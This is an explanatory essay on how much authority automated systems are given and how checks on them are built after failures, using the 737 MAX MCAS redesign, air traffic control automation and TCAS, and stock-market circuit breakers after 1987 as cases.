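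On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS pushed the nose down twice before the pilots switched off the stabiliser's motor, as the procedure required. By then the stabiliser was badly out of position, and they could move it only by turning a wheel by hand. They had left the engines at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying faster than its maximum operating speed. At that speed the force of the air on the tail makes the wheel very hard to turn.

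The pilots apparently turned the motor back on to use the electric trim. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

When Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in 2022, their American and French counterparts complained that it paid too little attention to the crew's mistakes, such as failing to reduce power. Both sides may be right. A better crew might have survived, but the temporary fix had left MCAS with its full authority and relied on every crew to counteract it when it misfired.

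The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after every other major aviation authority had done so. It said it had waited for satellite data and wreckage linking the two crashes.

### The new limits

The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft to fly again in November 2020. This time the agency handled every MCAS-related approval itself, and its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. Each of the main changes addresses a particular failure.

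| Failure | Change |
|---|---|
| One bad sensor could trigger MCAS | The computers compare both sensors |
| MCAS acted again after each correction by the pilot | MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high |
| Repeated commands overpowered the elevators | MCAS stops while the pilot can still control the aircraft with the column |
| A computer fault could move the stabiliser | Each flight control computer checks the other's commands |
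| Pilots didn't recognise the problem | Pilots train in a simulator and have revised procedures |

The flight computers compare readings from two sensors. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computers switch off MCAS for the rest of the flight. For smaller differences, they use the middle of three numbers: the two current readings and the value they used last. If the last value was 5 degrees and the sensors now show 4 and 9, the computers use 5, so a brief error in one sensor has little effect. If the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one sensor, however, MCAS keeps working with the other alone. The FAA considered a second failure on the same flight extremely improbable.

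MCAS can now activate only once per event, so its maximum command, still 2.5 degrees, is also the total for that event. Trimming against MCAS no longer resets it, and it can't act again until the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold.

The computers record the stabiliser's position when MCAS first acts. If the stabiliser moves so far from that position that the pilot might lose control, they switch off MCAS and Speed Trim for the rest of the flight. The FAA doesn't expect this limit ever to operate, because the first two changes should prevent the problem. But like other fixed limits, it protects against causes the engineers haven't thought of.

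The 737 MAX has two flight control computers, and each now monitors the other. It calculates what the stabiliser should be doing and compares the answer with the other computer's commands. If they disagree for a total of one second, the monitor blocks the faulty commands. Neither crash involved this kind of fault. The FAA and Boeing found it while reviewing the redesign and testing it in a simulator, and they also found wiring that did not meet a 2007 safety rule. Reviewers can therefore find dangerous faults before an accident if they have enough time and reason to look, but they looked this closely at the 737 MAX only after two crashes.

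Pilots at US airlines must complete special training, including a session in a full flight simulator, before they fly the 737 MAX. Boeing had spent years trying to avoid a simulator requirement. The revised checklist for a runaway stabiliser also tells pilots to control their speed and notes that flying slower makes the hand wheel easier to turn. The alert that warns pilots when sensors disagree now works on every MAX.

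### Removing the deadline

A new requirement led to these changes. After any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on "the timeliness of the flightcrew". Pilots can still override MCAS with the trim switch or turn off the motor, but the aircraft should now remain controllable even if they take a minute to do so or never do it.

Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in a million, and 95 crews in 100 would respond in time. If the aircraft crashes whenever they don't, there will be one crash for every 20 million flights. Training that raises the figure to 98 would reduce this to one in 50 million. A limit built into the aircraft can remove the danger however quickly the crew responds, provided the limit works.

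The requirement is more useful than a rule to install two sensors, because it applies to faults nobody has yet found. For example, the FAA made Boeing address a fault that was extremely unlikely but would have required pilots to act quickly. The monitor across the computers guards against that fault.

### Disagreement over the repair

Some regulators wanted Boeing to go further. In November 2019 an official at Canada's aviation authority emailed his foreign counterparts to suggest removing MCAS altogether. The FAA answers that the aircraft would break the agency's handling rules without MCAS or something comparable, and that Boeing had not offered an alternative. That is a legal reason for keeping MCAS, but it does not settle whether a different aerodynamic design would have been safer.

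Canada and the European Union cleared the 737 MAX in January 2021 with conditions of their own. Both let pilots cut the power to a stick shaker that is giving a false warning, which the FAA did not allow. European regulators also wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data, because a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. Boeing agreed to develop software that estimates the angle from other measurements. Airlines in China did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

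The hand wheel remained a concern too. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), written by experts who had not worked on the original certification, found the redesign safe and concluded that turning the wheel doesn't require exceptional strength. But the finding about the wheel covers only the speeds at which the aircraft is certified to fly, and the Ethiopian aircraft exceeded them. The board left several matters for later, including how to help pilots decide which warning to deal with first. It also recommended special training on the trim system for pilots of all 737s.

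### The reform law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can control the aircraft without a command from the pilots, and how that system might fail. The FAA may not delegate the approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. It must also approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and the law forbids managers to interfere with those employees' work for the FAA. These rules address most of what went wrong with the review of MCAS, but they depend on the FAA having enough expert staff to apply them.

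Congress soon relaxed one part of the law under commercial pressure. The law barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner after December 2022 unless it had a modern system for ranking warnings. Boeing was still seeking certification for two more versions of the 737 MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which lack such a system. It argued that a different cockpit would confuse pilots who fly several versions, and Congress exempted both planes.

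In return, Congress required the extra source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stick shaker, and ordered airlines to add both to existing aircraft. Airlines have three years to do this from the day the FAA certifies the MAX 10, so any delay in certification gives the older aircraft more time to fly without the improvements. The FAA had not certified the MAX 10 by the end of 2025.

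The FAA continued to delegate certification work to Boeing after the crashes. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its certification staff had made retaliation against them harder but still possible. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority to do this work through mid-2028.

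## Why air traffic control computers still mostly advise

The computers that help air traffic controllers have much less authority than MCAS had. They warn of conflicts, in which two aircraft are due to pass too close together, and some suggest a solution. A controller still decides what to do and gives pilots their instructions, known as clearances. This arrangement shows restraint only if people could have given the computers more authority and chose not to. In 1981 the US government planned to automate most of this work, but the plan failed.

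### The plan to automate in stages

En-route controllers handle aircraft between airports. Each watches a block of airspace, called a sector, and normally keeps aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. *The AERA Concept* (Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis, 1981) described a system for the FAA that would do the routine part of this job. AERA, short for Automated En Route Air Traffic Control, would project flight plans 10 to 30 minutes ahead, find conflicts, work out how to avoid them and send the clearances to pilots. The controller would manage the system and deal with situations too complex for it.

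The main attraction of automation was saving fuel. Controllers kept flights from New York to Washington at 16,000–17,000 feet, well below the most efficient height, so the planes burned 7–8% more fuel. The rule separated these flights from higher traffic, but without it a conflict would have arisen only about 1% of the time. A computer could coordinate each flight individually, which controllers were unable to do.

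Two years later Lipps and Swedish (1983), in *Operational and Functional Description of the AERA Packages*, divided the work into six stages.

| Stage | What the computer would do | What the controller would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | Predict flight paths and warn of conflicts | Find a solution and issue the clearance |
| 1.02 | Look further ahead, allow for moving weather and give reminders | The same |
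| 2.01 | Suggest a general type of manoeuvre | Fill in the details |
| 2.02 | Offer several complete solutions | Choose one and approve the clearance before the computer sends it |
| 2.03 | Offer one solution | Approve it, after which the computer sends the clearance unless the controller vetoes it |
| 3 | Solve routine conflicts and send the clearances | Deal with special situations |

Only the last stage would have given the computer full operational control. Lipps and Swedish warned that full automation "may never be completely achieved", and that moving too quickly could cause problems with safety, training and acceptance by controllers.

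Domogala's *Back To The Future*, an article for the international controllers' federation, dates the project to the aftermath of the 1981 strike, when President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 controllers. But the concept paper appeared more than four months before the strike, so the strike may have made the idea more attractive but can't have been its origin.

### Why the programme collapsed

AERA needed new computers, which the FAA planned to buy through a much larger programme, the Advanced Automation System. In *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan*, Nelson (2024) recalls working on both projects at MITRE, the non-profit research organisation that developed AERA. Under the 1985 schedule, the first AERA software would be in use by 1993 and the last stage by 2000.

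The larger programme failed first. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Advance Automation System* (1998), the FAA's cost estimate rose from $4.8 billion in 1988 to as much as $7 billion, and important parts were up to eight years late. The FAA had asked for systems with only about three seconds of downtime a year. On average, every line of IBM's software for the new controller workstations needed rewriting once. In 1994 the FAA cancelled the part of the programme that was meant to include AERA. The government had spent about $2.6 billion on the whole programme and lost about $1.5 billion of it.

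Nelson blames Congress for ending a programme whose benefits outweighed its costs. But according to the Inspector General, the FAA restructured the programme itself, after receiving most of the money it had requested. Li (1994), testifying for Congress's audit office in *Advanced Automation System*, also blamed an overambitious plan, weak supervision of IBM and the FAA's indecision about what it wanted. Nelson agrees that the management was at fault but thinks the concept was sound. Nobody can be sure, because AERA's automatic stage never reached an operational test. Nelson also admits that MITRE had not built prototypes detailed enough to develop his ideas about the controller's new role as a supervisor.

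According to Li's testimony, the FAA still planned in April 1994 to introduce fully automated AERA from 2000. But Li also said the version before it could bring airlines the same benefits, since the two differed only in whether the computer needed a person. Airlines could therefore have had their direct routes without letting the computer make the final decisions. The wider programme was not expected to save the FAA money either, because MITRE's analysts thought the new equipment would cost more to maintain.

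Four years later, an expert panel requested by the FAA made a deliberate case for stopping at advice. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommended that, for tasks with more uncertainty and risk, automation should do no more than suggest a preferred action. Like Bainbridge, the panel expected unused skills to fade, and it added that automation would allow more air traffic, which would make emergencies harder to handle. It left room for more automation if designers could prevent these problems. In the United States, then, the computers at first remained advisory because a programme collapsed, and experts gave good reasons for keeping them that way only afterwards.

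### What controllers use instead

The simplest tool, the conflict alert, projects aircraft forward at their current speed and warns of conflicts a few minutes away at most. Nelson recalls the nickname "snitch patch" for early software that detected conflicts controllers had not corrected.

A conflict probe looks further ahead. MITRE's version, the User Request Evaluation Tool, uses flight plans, winds and the performance of each type of aircraft to predict positions 20 minutes ahead. It marks likely conflicts in red and possible ones in amber, and a controller can use it to test a new route before offering it to a pilot. In an Indianapolis trial described by the National Research Council, controllers with the tool ordered fewer manoeuvres and no aircraft came too close. Without it, they had cautiously moved some aircraft that would have passed safely anyway. As far as Nelson knew, a probe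 of this kind was the only part of AERA in operation by 2011. The FAA has since built one into the main software at its en-route centres.

Some tools also recommend what to do. Since 1991 controllers in Frankfurt have had a program that puts one of four letters beside each arriving aircraft to show whether to speed it up, leave it alone, delay it briefly or hold it for longer. A NASA system tested in Dallas and Denver recommended specific speeds and altitudes, and traffic flow improved by 13%. Controllers still had to speak each clearance to the pilot. The panel thought this made them more likely to consider it than if they sent it with one keystroke.

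Controllers can become dependent even on an advisory tool. If a sector can safely take 15 aircraft without the tool and managers allow 20 with it, the controller can reject any single suggestion but can't safely manage the traffic if the tool fails. The panel therefore recommended that recovery from a failure should not depend on skills that controllers are likely to lose.

### What simulations show

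The FAA tested a program that suggested solutions to potential conflicts between aircraft on 12 working en-route controllers (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013, *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*). The program proposed a solution as soon as a controller began to enter a clearance. The controllers solved potential conflicts quickly, and most rated the program favourably, but it did not change their workload or the time and distance that aircraft flew. With only 12 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. In at least one case, the program recommended an altitude that was wrong for the aircraft's direction of travel, and the controller had to work around it.

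In a NASA simulation with two to three times the normal traffic, automation solved over 98% of conflicts. This is strong evidence of capability, because no controller could handle that much traffic by hand. But the remaining conflicts are still a problem. Conflicts involve pairs of aircraft, so three times the traffic produces roughly nine times as many. If a group of sectors now has 100 conflicts in a day, it would have about 900, and a system that solved 98% would leave 18. Controllers would face fewer conflicts than today, but these would probably be the hardest ones, in much denser traffic.

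### Why nobody took the last step

Procurement failure explains why AERA was late, but it can't fully explain why air traffic control computers still mostly advise, because Europe also retreated from full automation. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, worked on a fully automatic system called ARC2000. According to the National Research Council, the system's developers had difficulty writing efficient methods for resolving conflicts between aircraft. Ideas from ARC2000 went into a later tool that shows dangerous areas on a screen and leaves the controller to steer aircraft around them. In a 1995 trial, 32 controllers from eight organisations were very enthusiastic about this tool, though the wider set of tools increased the team's total workload.

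Controllers' unions had reasons to resist a system that could replace their members, but their resistance was probably not the main obstacle to automation. If it had been, the best time to automate should have been between 1981, when the US government broke the controllers' union, and 1987, when controllers next had a national union. The FAA still needed controllers' cooperation during those years, and it set up teams of them to advise on AERA.

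Another obstacle is that some aircraft have no data link, so a computer can't send them clearances that way. The 1981 paper proposed using an automatic voice for these aircraft. Europe has required data links on most airliners at high altitude since 2020, yet controllers there still separate the traffic, so missing equipment can't be the only obstacle.

Legal liability may discourage air traffic organisations from letting software decide, but keeping a person in charge doesn't remove that liability. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of an air traffic company, including managers, over a collision that happened while a controller was directing the aircraft.

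The most convincing explanation is that it is expensive to prove an automatic system can cope with rare events its designers didn't model. If a system handles *n* independent conflicts without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand successes would rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. Showing that the system fails less than once in ten million conflicts would take about 30 million successes without a failure, and the simulated conflicts would have to include unusual ones. Human controllers never had to pass such a test, because they already had decades of safe operation. Few organisations have much reason to pay for this proof when a system that only advises controllers gives airlines most of the benefit.

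Better records could help to tell these explanations apart. An air traffic organisation could log every suggestion that controllers reject and simulate what would have happened if they had accepted it. If many of those suggestions would have caused trouble, controllers are still catching events that the software doesn't model. If almost none would have, and the organisation still refused to automate despite solid evidence of safety, then liability, unions or a deliberate preference for human control would be more likely reasons.

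### When the computer outranks the controller

A computer's command already takes priority over a controller's in one situation, when two aircraft are about to collide. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which works independently of the ground. Congress required it on US airliners after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. TCAS signals the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their height, and calculates how fast they are approaching. If it predicts a collision within about half a minute, it tells the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

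Two airliners approaching head-on at 480 knots each would close the usual five-mile separation in about 19 seconds. In that time, a controller has to notice the problem on a radar picture several seconds old, choose a solution and speak to each crew in turn. TCAS is faster, but its solution is reliable only if neither crew does the opposite of what it instructs. Pilots therefore need to know in advance whether to follow TCAS or the controller if their instructions conflict.

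On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying many schoolchildren and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, and technicians had taken the visual conflict alert out of service for maintenance. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, ordered a climb, while the Boeing's ordered a descent. The rules did not make it clear enough that pilots should follow TCAS over a controller. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute after the TCAS orders, killing all 71 people aboard the two aircraft.

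Nelson attributes the accident to a controller overriding TCAS, but the controller didn't know what TCAS had told either crew. The Tupolev's pilots had to choose between the controller's order and the one from TCAS, and German investigators found that the guidance available to them was incomplete and partly contradictory. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow a TCAS command even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once they report that they are following a TCAS command, the controller must not try to change their flight path.

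In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. About 100 people were injured in the violent manoeuvre to avoid the other plane. Japan asked the International Civil Aviation Organization for a clearer rule, but the agency acted only after the Überlingen mid-air collision in 2002. This supports the view that industries build serious checks only after disasters.

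On most airliners the pilot still has to fly the manoeuvre, so TCAS is technically an advisory system, but pilots are obliged to follow its advice. On some newer Airbus aircraft the autopilot flies the manoeuvre unless the pilot intervenes. Neither unions nor fear of liability stopped regulators from giving TCAS priority over a controller's instructions. It has one narrow job, and it acts only when a controller has almost no time left to do that job better.

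### SMART and the promise of a human decision

On 21 September 2026 the FAA began limited use of its newest tool, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), at the three main airports serving Washington, D.C. It helps traffic managers match the number of flights to the available space, but it doesn't keep individual aircraft apart. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that SMART combines 200 streams of data, including weather and controller staffing, to plan hours, days or weeks ahead. Air Space Intelligence built it under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million.

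Suppose SMART predicts that 50 flights will reach an airport during an hour when a storm will leave room for only 40. Before the flights take off, it might suggest moving ten of them to quieter times. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised that "it's always going to be a human" who manages US airspace. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* quotes an FAA statement that FAA staff review every recommendation and that local leaders at air traffic facilities can decline it.

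That keeps SMART formally advisory, and its mistakes should be easier to correct than a wrong turn in flight because staff usually have hours to reconsider. But a manager who doubts a plan based on 200 data streams may have no practical way to check it. The FAA could show whether the review works as a check by publishing how often staff decline a recommendation and what happens when they do.

SMART may also shift authority from airlines to the FAA. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told senators that the agency needs to manage traffic itself instead of relying on airlines "to simply schedule however they want", according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). An airline whose flight is moved to a less popular hour loses some control over its schedule, even when a person at the FAA approves the change.

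Dave Riley, a retired controller interviewed by WWNO, isn't worried about SMART acting outside human control, since controllers will still separate aircraft. He doubts it will do much about the shortage of thousands of controllers, which forces many current controllers to work overtime. The controllers' union says it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and can't yet judge how it will affect controllers' work. In 1998 the National Research Council urged the FAA to involve users from the early stages of any new automation, as the developers of the earlier conflict probe had done.

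## Portfolio insurance, the 1987 crash and market circuit breakers

US stock exchanges had no rule for halting the whole market before 19 October 1987, when share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day. They adopted circuit breakers a year later and have changed them several times since. The history of these rules is a good test of whether a check built after a failure works and lasts.

### A rule for selling as prices fall

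Portfolio insurance let a pension fund hold more shares while limiting how much it could lose. The fund chose a floor, the lowest value it would accept, and hired a specialist firm. The firm used a computer model to calculate how much of the fund should be in shares at each level of the market. When prices fell, the firm usually sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. If the index kept falling, the fund gained on the futures, which offset losses on its shares. Futures were also quicker and cheaper to sell than hundreds of different shares.

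Suppose a fund worth $100 million has a floor of $80 million and follows a simplified rule:

exposure to shares = 3 × (value of the fund − $80 million)

It starts with $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how it changes over three falls of 10% each.

| Total fall in the index | Value of the fund | Amount above the floor | Exposure allowed | Futures to sell |
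|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 94.0 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 12.0 |
| 19% | 89.8 | 9.8 | 29.4 | 8.4 |
| 27.1% | 86.9 | 6.9 | 20.6 | 5.9 |

The fund lost only 13%, but it had to find a buyer at every step. A single fund could expect to find one, but by October 1987 many funds were following similar rules. The Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) put the total under portfolio insurance at $60–90 billion. It found that under a typical model, a fund would sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall, which meant sales of at least $12 billion across all the funds.

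Sales on that scale can cause prices to fall further. Suppose other investors will buy $12 billion of futures only if prices drop another 5 percentage points. Under the models, that drop requires about $6 billion more in sales, which lowers prices by another 2.5 points, and so on. The original 10% fall grows to about 20%. The funds believed they could all sell quickly, which the task force called an "illusion of liquidity".

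*Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, an article on an investment firm's website, points out that nobody had recruited investors to take the other side of these trades. After the crash, Robert Ferguson and John O'Brien proposed contracts that would commit buyers to purchase futures at set prices if the market fell.

### Who made the decision to sell

Portfolio insurance was formally an advisory system, because people still placed the orders. But a fund that had bought the protection had in effect agreed in advance to sell whenever the model's rule required it. Refusing to sell during a fall would have meant giving up the protection just when the fund needed it, so the real authority lay in the rule.

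The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms described one client that had followed its adviser's instructions exactly in the three days before the crash. Over the weekend, the adviser told it to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. But most portfolio insurers had fallen behind their models, and by Friday's close they had sold less than $4 billion of the $12 billion or more that the models required.

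Some of this delay may have been human judgment, but insurers also struggled to trade fast enough. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, the leading firm in the business, said on the day of the crash that the wild market had kept it from making all the futures sales its clients needed. The delay also made matters worse, because other traders could see that the insurers had more to sell and sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

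### Monday 19 October

The fall began the previous Wednesday, when the government announced a larger trade deficit than investors had expected and members of Congress proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday's close, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, had fallen more than 250 points, or about 10%.

On Monday morning there were so many sell orders that many of the New York Stock Exchange's specialists, the dealers responsible for trading in particular shares, didn't start trading them for an hour. The published index still used Friday's prices for those shares, which made futures look unusually cheap. That misled index arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between share and futures prices by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They sold shares, planning to buy futures later, but the shares opened far lower than they expected.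 When they rushed to buy futures, the market rallied for about an hour.

Lindsey and Pecora describe the rest of the day in *10 Years After*. Portfolio insurers' selling overwhelmed the rally at about 11:40 a.m., and the Dow fell almost 9% by 2 p.m. By then the exchange's electronic order system was so slow that arbitrageurs stopped using it. Arbitrageurs had been the main buyers of the futures that insurers were selling, so futures fell far below the price of the shares. Investors took this as a sign that shares would fall too, and held back. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes and closed down 508 points, or 22.6%.

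The portfolio insurers' share of the selling depends on how it is measured. On the day of the crash, three insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, out of almost $21 billion traded, and three sold $2.8 billion of futures in a market of almost $20 billion. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, counted portfolio insurance and index arbitrage together and found that they made up no more than 20% of the day's trading in S&P 500 shares, but more than 60% in three ten-minute periods after 1 p.m.

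On Tuesday the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where most index futures traded, improvised a trading halt at 12:15 p.m., after futures had fallen 27% in little more than two hours. The Dow then rose 125 points in 45 minutes, but began to slide again when futures trading resumed. It recovered only after large companies announced they would buy back their own shares. The task force concluded that exchanges should plan their halts in advance instead of relying on the "circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

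### The case for the insurers

A panel of three academic economists and a lawyer, appointed by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, disputed much of this account. In *Final Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, Miller, Hawke and colleagues (1988) argued that selling had hit New York and Chicago at the same time, and that futures seemed to lead only because New York opened late. They estimated that portfolio insurers' futures sales equalled 20–30% of all sales on the New York Stock Exchange, so other investors had sold several times as much. They also mocked the SEC staff's ten-minute peaks, since trades take place one after another and insurers could account for every sale in a short enough interval.

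Their best argument was that prices fell as far in many countries without portfolio insurance. The economist Richard Roll compared 23 national markets and reached a similar conclusion. London's index was down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened. But a storm had closed the London market on Friday, so some of its fall was a late reaction to Friday's losses in New York.

The panel's staff also looked for a link between price changes and trading by pension funds and brokers in each 15-minute period, and found none that was statistically reliable. This test could miss an effect the insurers had on prices if traders sold earlier because they expected the insurers to sell. Miller and colleagues accepted that fear of the insurers' sales might have mattered, and proposed publishing information about insurers' pending orders.

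Mark Mitchell and Jeffry Netter argued in 1989 that the takeover tax proposal had triggered the decline. The proposal explains the days before the crash better than Monday itself, when no comparable news arrived. Slow order handling explains more of what happened on Monday afternoon, and the two inquiries largely agreed on this. Miller and colleagues observed that the markets were most chaotic when arbitrage between them had broken down. Portfolio insurance most likely sped up and deepened a fall that had already begun, though nobody has shown by how much.

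Regulators never banned portfolio insurance. Its use shrank after the crash because customers had seen it fail, and Miller and colleagues called the problem "largely self-correcting". The new checks applied to the market as a whole and to the arbitrageurs.

### Thresholds that shrank by themselves

In October 1988 the exchanges agreed to stop trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400. These drops were about 12% and 19% of the index at the time. The officials who recommended the rule expected quarterly reviews to keep the percentages roughly constant, but the exchanges did not change the point thresholds while the Dow more than doubled. By July 1996 a fall of 4.5% would have triggered the first halt.

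| In force from | First halt | Second halt | Third halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 points (12%), 1 hour | 400 points (19%), 2 hours | None |
| July 1996 | 250 points (4.5%), 30 minutes | 400 points (7%), 1 hour | None |
| Early 1997 | 350 points (5.4%), 30 minutes | 550 points (8.5%), 1 hour | None |
| April 1998 | 10%, up to 1 hour | 20%, up to 2 hours or the rest of the day | 30%, rest of the day |
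| 2013 | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 20%, rest of the day |

Neglect made this check stricter, although it usually weakens checks, and the danger was that trading would stop when nothing was wrong. Gould (1988), a US Treasury official, had warned Congress that narrow limits causing frequent shutdowns would be "self-defeating".

Trading stopped under these rules for the first time on 27 October 1997, after a financial crisis in Asia had unsettled investors. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, which by then was a fall of only 4.54%. Trading resumed at 3:06, but at 3:30 the index reached the 550-point threshold. This triggered a one-hour halt, so the market closed for the day 30 minutes early. The next day the Dow rose 4.7%.

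The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) drew on interviews with the most active firms and found that the first halt had been harmless but of little use. Most traders waited for it to end. The market had fallen as far as the level that triggered the halt on 11 days since 1945, and there was little sign that buyers were running out. Six months after the halt, the exchanges replaced points with percentages and began to recalculate the thresholds every quarter.

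The new thresholds were too high for the next emergency, the flash crash of May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9%, short of the 10% threshold, and recovered within minutes. The SEC then approved lower thresholds, based on the S&P 500 and recalculated daily, and separate price bands for individual shares. Regulators and exchanges had kept the circuit breaker for more than twenty years, but they corrected it mainly after events exposed its faults.

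### A check that did not last

The New York Stock Exchange also restricted index arbitrage directly. From 1988, its Rule 80A barred firms from using its automated system for these trades once the Dow had moved 50 points, then about 2.5%, from the previous day's close. In 1990 the exchange switched to a milder restriction that let arbitrageurs sell a share in a falling market only when its price was ticking up.

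The exchange's original proposal had allowed it to adjust the 50-point trigger, but the exchange did not do so. According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), a committee of US financial regulators, the restriction applied about twice a month in early 1991. By early 1998, 50 points was less than 1% of the Dow, and the restriction applied more than once a day on average. A second part of the rule delayed orders from trading programs for five minutes when futures fell 12 points. This delay took effect 37 times in 1997, but the delayed orders were never unbalanced enough to require a halt in any share.

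The committee's staff reviewed four studies of the restriction on arbitrage. One found that it cut index arbitrage by up to two thirds and made prices in the two markets slower to adjust to each other. Any calming effect on share prices was small. The committee advised the exchange to raise the trigger substantially or abolish the rule. In 1999 the exchange dropped the five-minute delay and changed the trigger to a percentage. In November 2007 it repealed the restriction on arbitrage too.

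The exchange repealed this check openly, after regulators had criticised it for years. Little evidence supported it, and it restricted the traders whose absence had made the 1987 crash worse. The repeal is therefore a weak example of industries relaxing their checks in calm years, although the timing fits that pessimistic view, since the worst of the financial crisis came less than a year later.

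### Four halts in March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker next stopped trading during the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | –8.0% | –7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | –9.6% | –9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | –12.2% | –12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | –9.8% | –5.2% |

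The fullest account is the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges, the brokerage industry's own regulator and advisers from large financial firms. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading promptly in each halt, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end. Coordination with the futures exchange in Chicago was still the weak point. Staff there learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts changed hands in the meantime.

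The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its evidence was that quoted prices became steadier after trading resumed. But three of the four halts came just after the market opened, when prices are often unsettled, and prices might have become steadier without a halt. The group included the organisations that run the circuit breaker.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results for the same four days. Shares became more volatile and cost more to trade immediately after reopening, but trading volume rose and buyers returned to the shares that had fallen most. The paper concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. Such effects are hard to prove because a market-wide halt leaves no US shares trading normally for comparison.

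In October 2020 the Chicago exchange began to reopen index futures five minutes before shares, to give investors a guide to prices. The SEC made the 7%, 13% and 20% thresholds permanent in March 2022. On 4 April 2025, after the United States announced broad tariffs, the S&P 500 fell almost 6%, which wasn't enough to trigger a halt.

### Whether a looming halt speeds up selling

The main objection to circuit breakers is that they may cause the falls they are meant to interrupt. Investors who expect the market to close may hurry to sell while they can. Economists call this the magnet effect.

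The SEC's staff looked for a magnet effect, in which an approaching halt speeds up selling, in the events of October 1997. The evidence was mixed before the first halt. The Dow came within seven points of the threshold at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered about 70 points, and trading volume didn't surge as the halt approached. The evidence looked stronger before the second halt. Shares in the S&P 500 fell at a rate of 0.03% per minute before the first halt and 0.10% per minute between the two. Traders knew that the second halt would end the day, and some seem to have moved their selling to futures because those trades were faster. The staff cautioned that a single day couldn't settle the matter, since the market was already falling fast.

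China's experience looks like a clearer case of the magnet effect. On 4 January 2016 the country introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Both halts took effect that afternoon and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. The securities regulator suspended the rule that night, after four trading days, citing the magnet effect. But investors had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The following Monday, with no circuit breaker in force, the main index still fell about 5%.

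Researchers disagree about whether the market halts of March 2020 had a magnet effect, in which prices fall faster as they near the threshold for a halt. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to do this. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade association with an interest in the answer, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group also saw no magnet effect, noting that the index fell past 7% after each halt and, on 16 March, stopped short of 13%. That is some evidence about the 13% threshold but very little about the 7% threshold, because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening and left traders little time to react.

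The design of the halts may explain some of the difference. In China, and in the United States in 1997, the second threshold was less than three percentage points beyond the first, and reaching it closed the market for the day. In the United States in 2020, the gap was six percentage points and reaching the second threshold would have stopped trading for only 15 minutes, so investors had less reason to rush to sell. A 20% fall still closes the US market for the day, but the Working Group drew no conclusion about a magnet effect near that threshold because it had no data.

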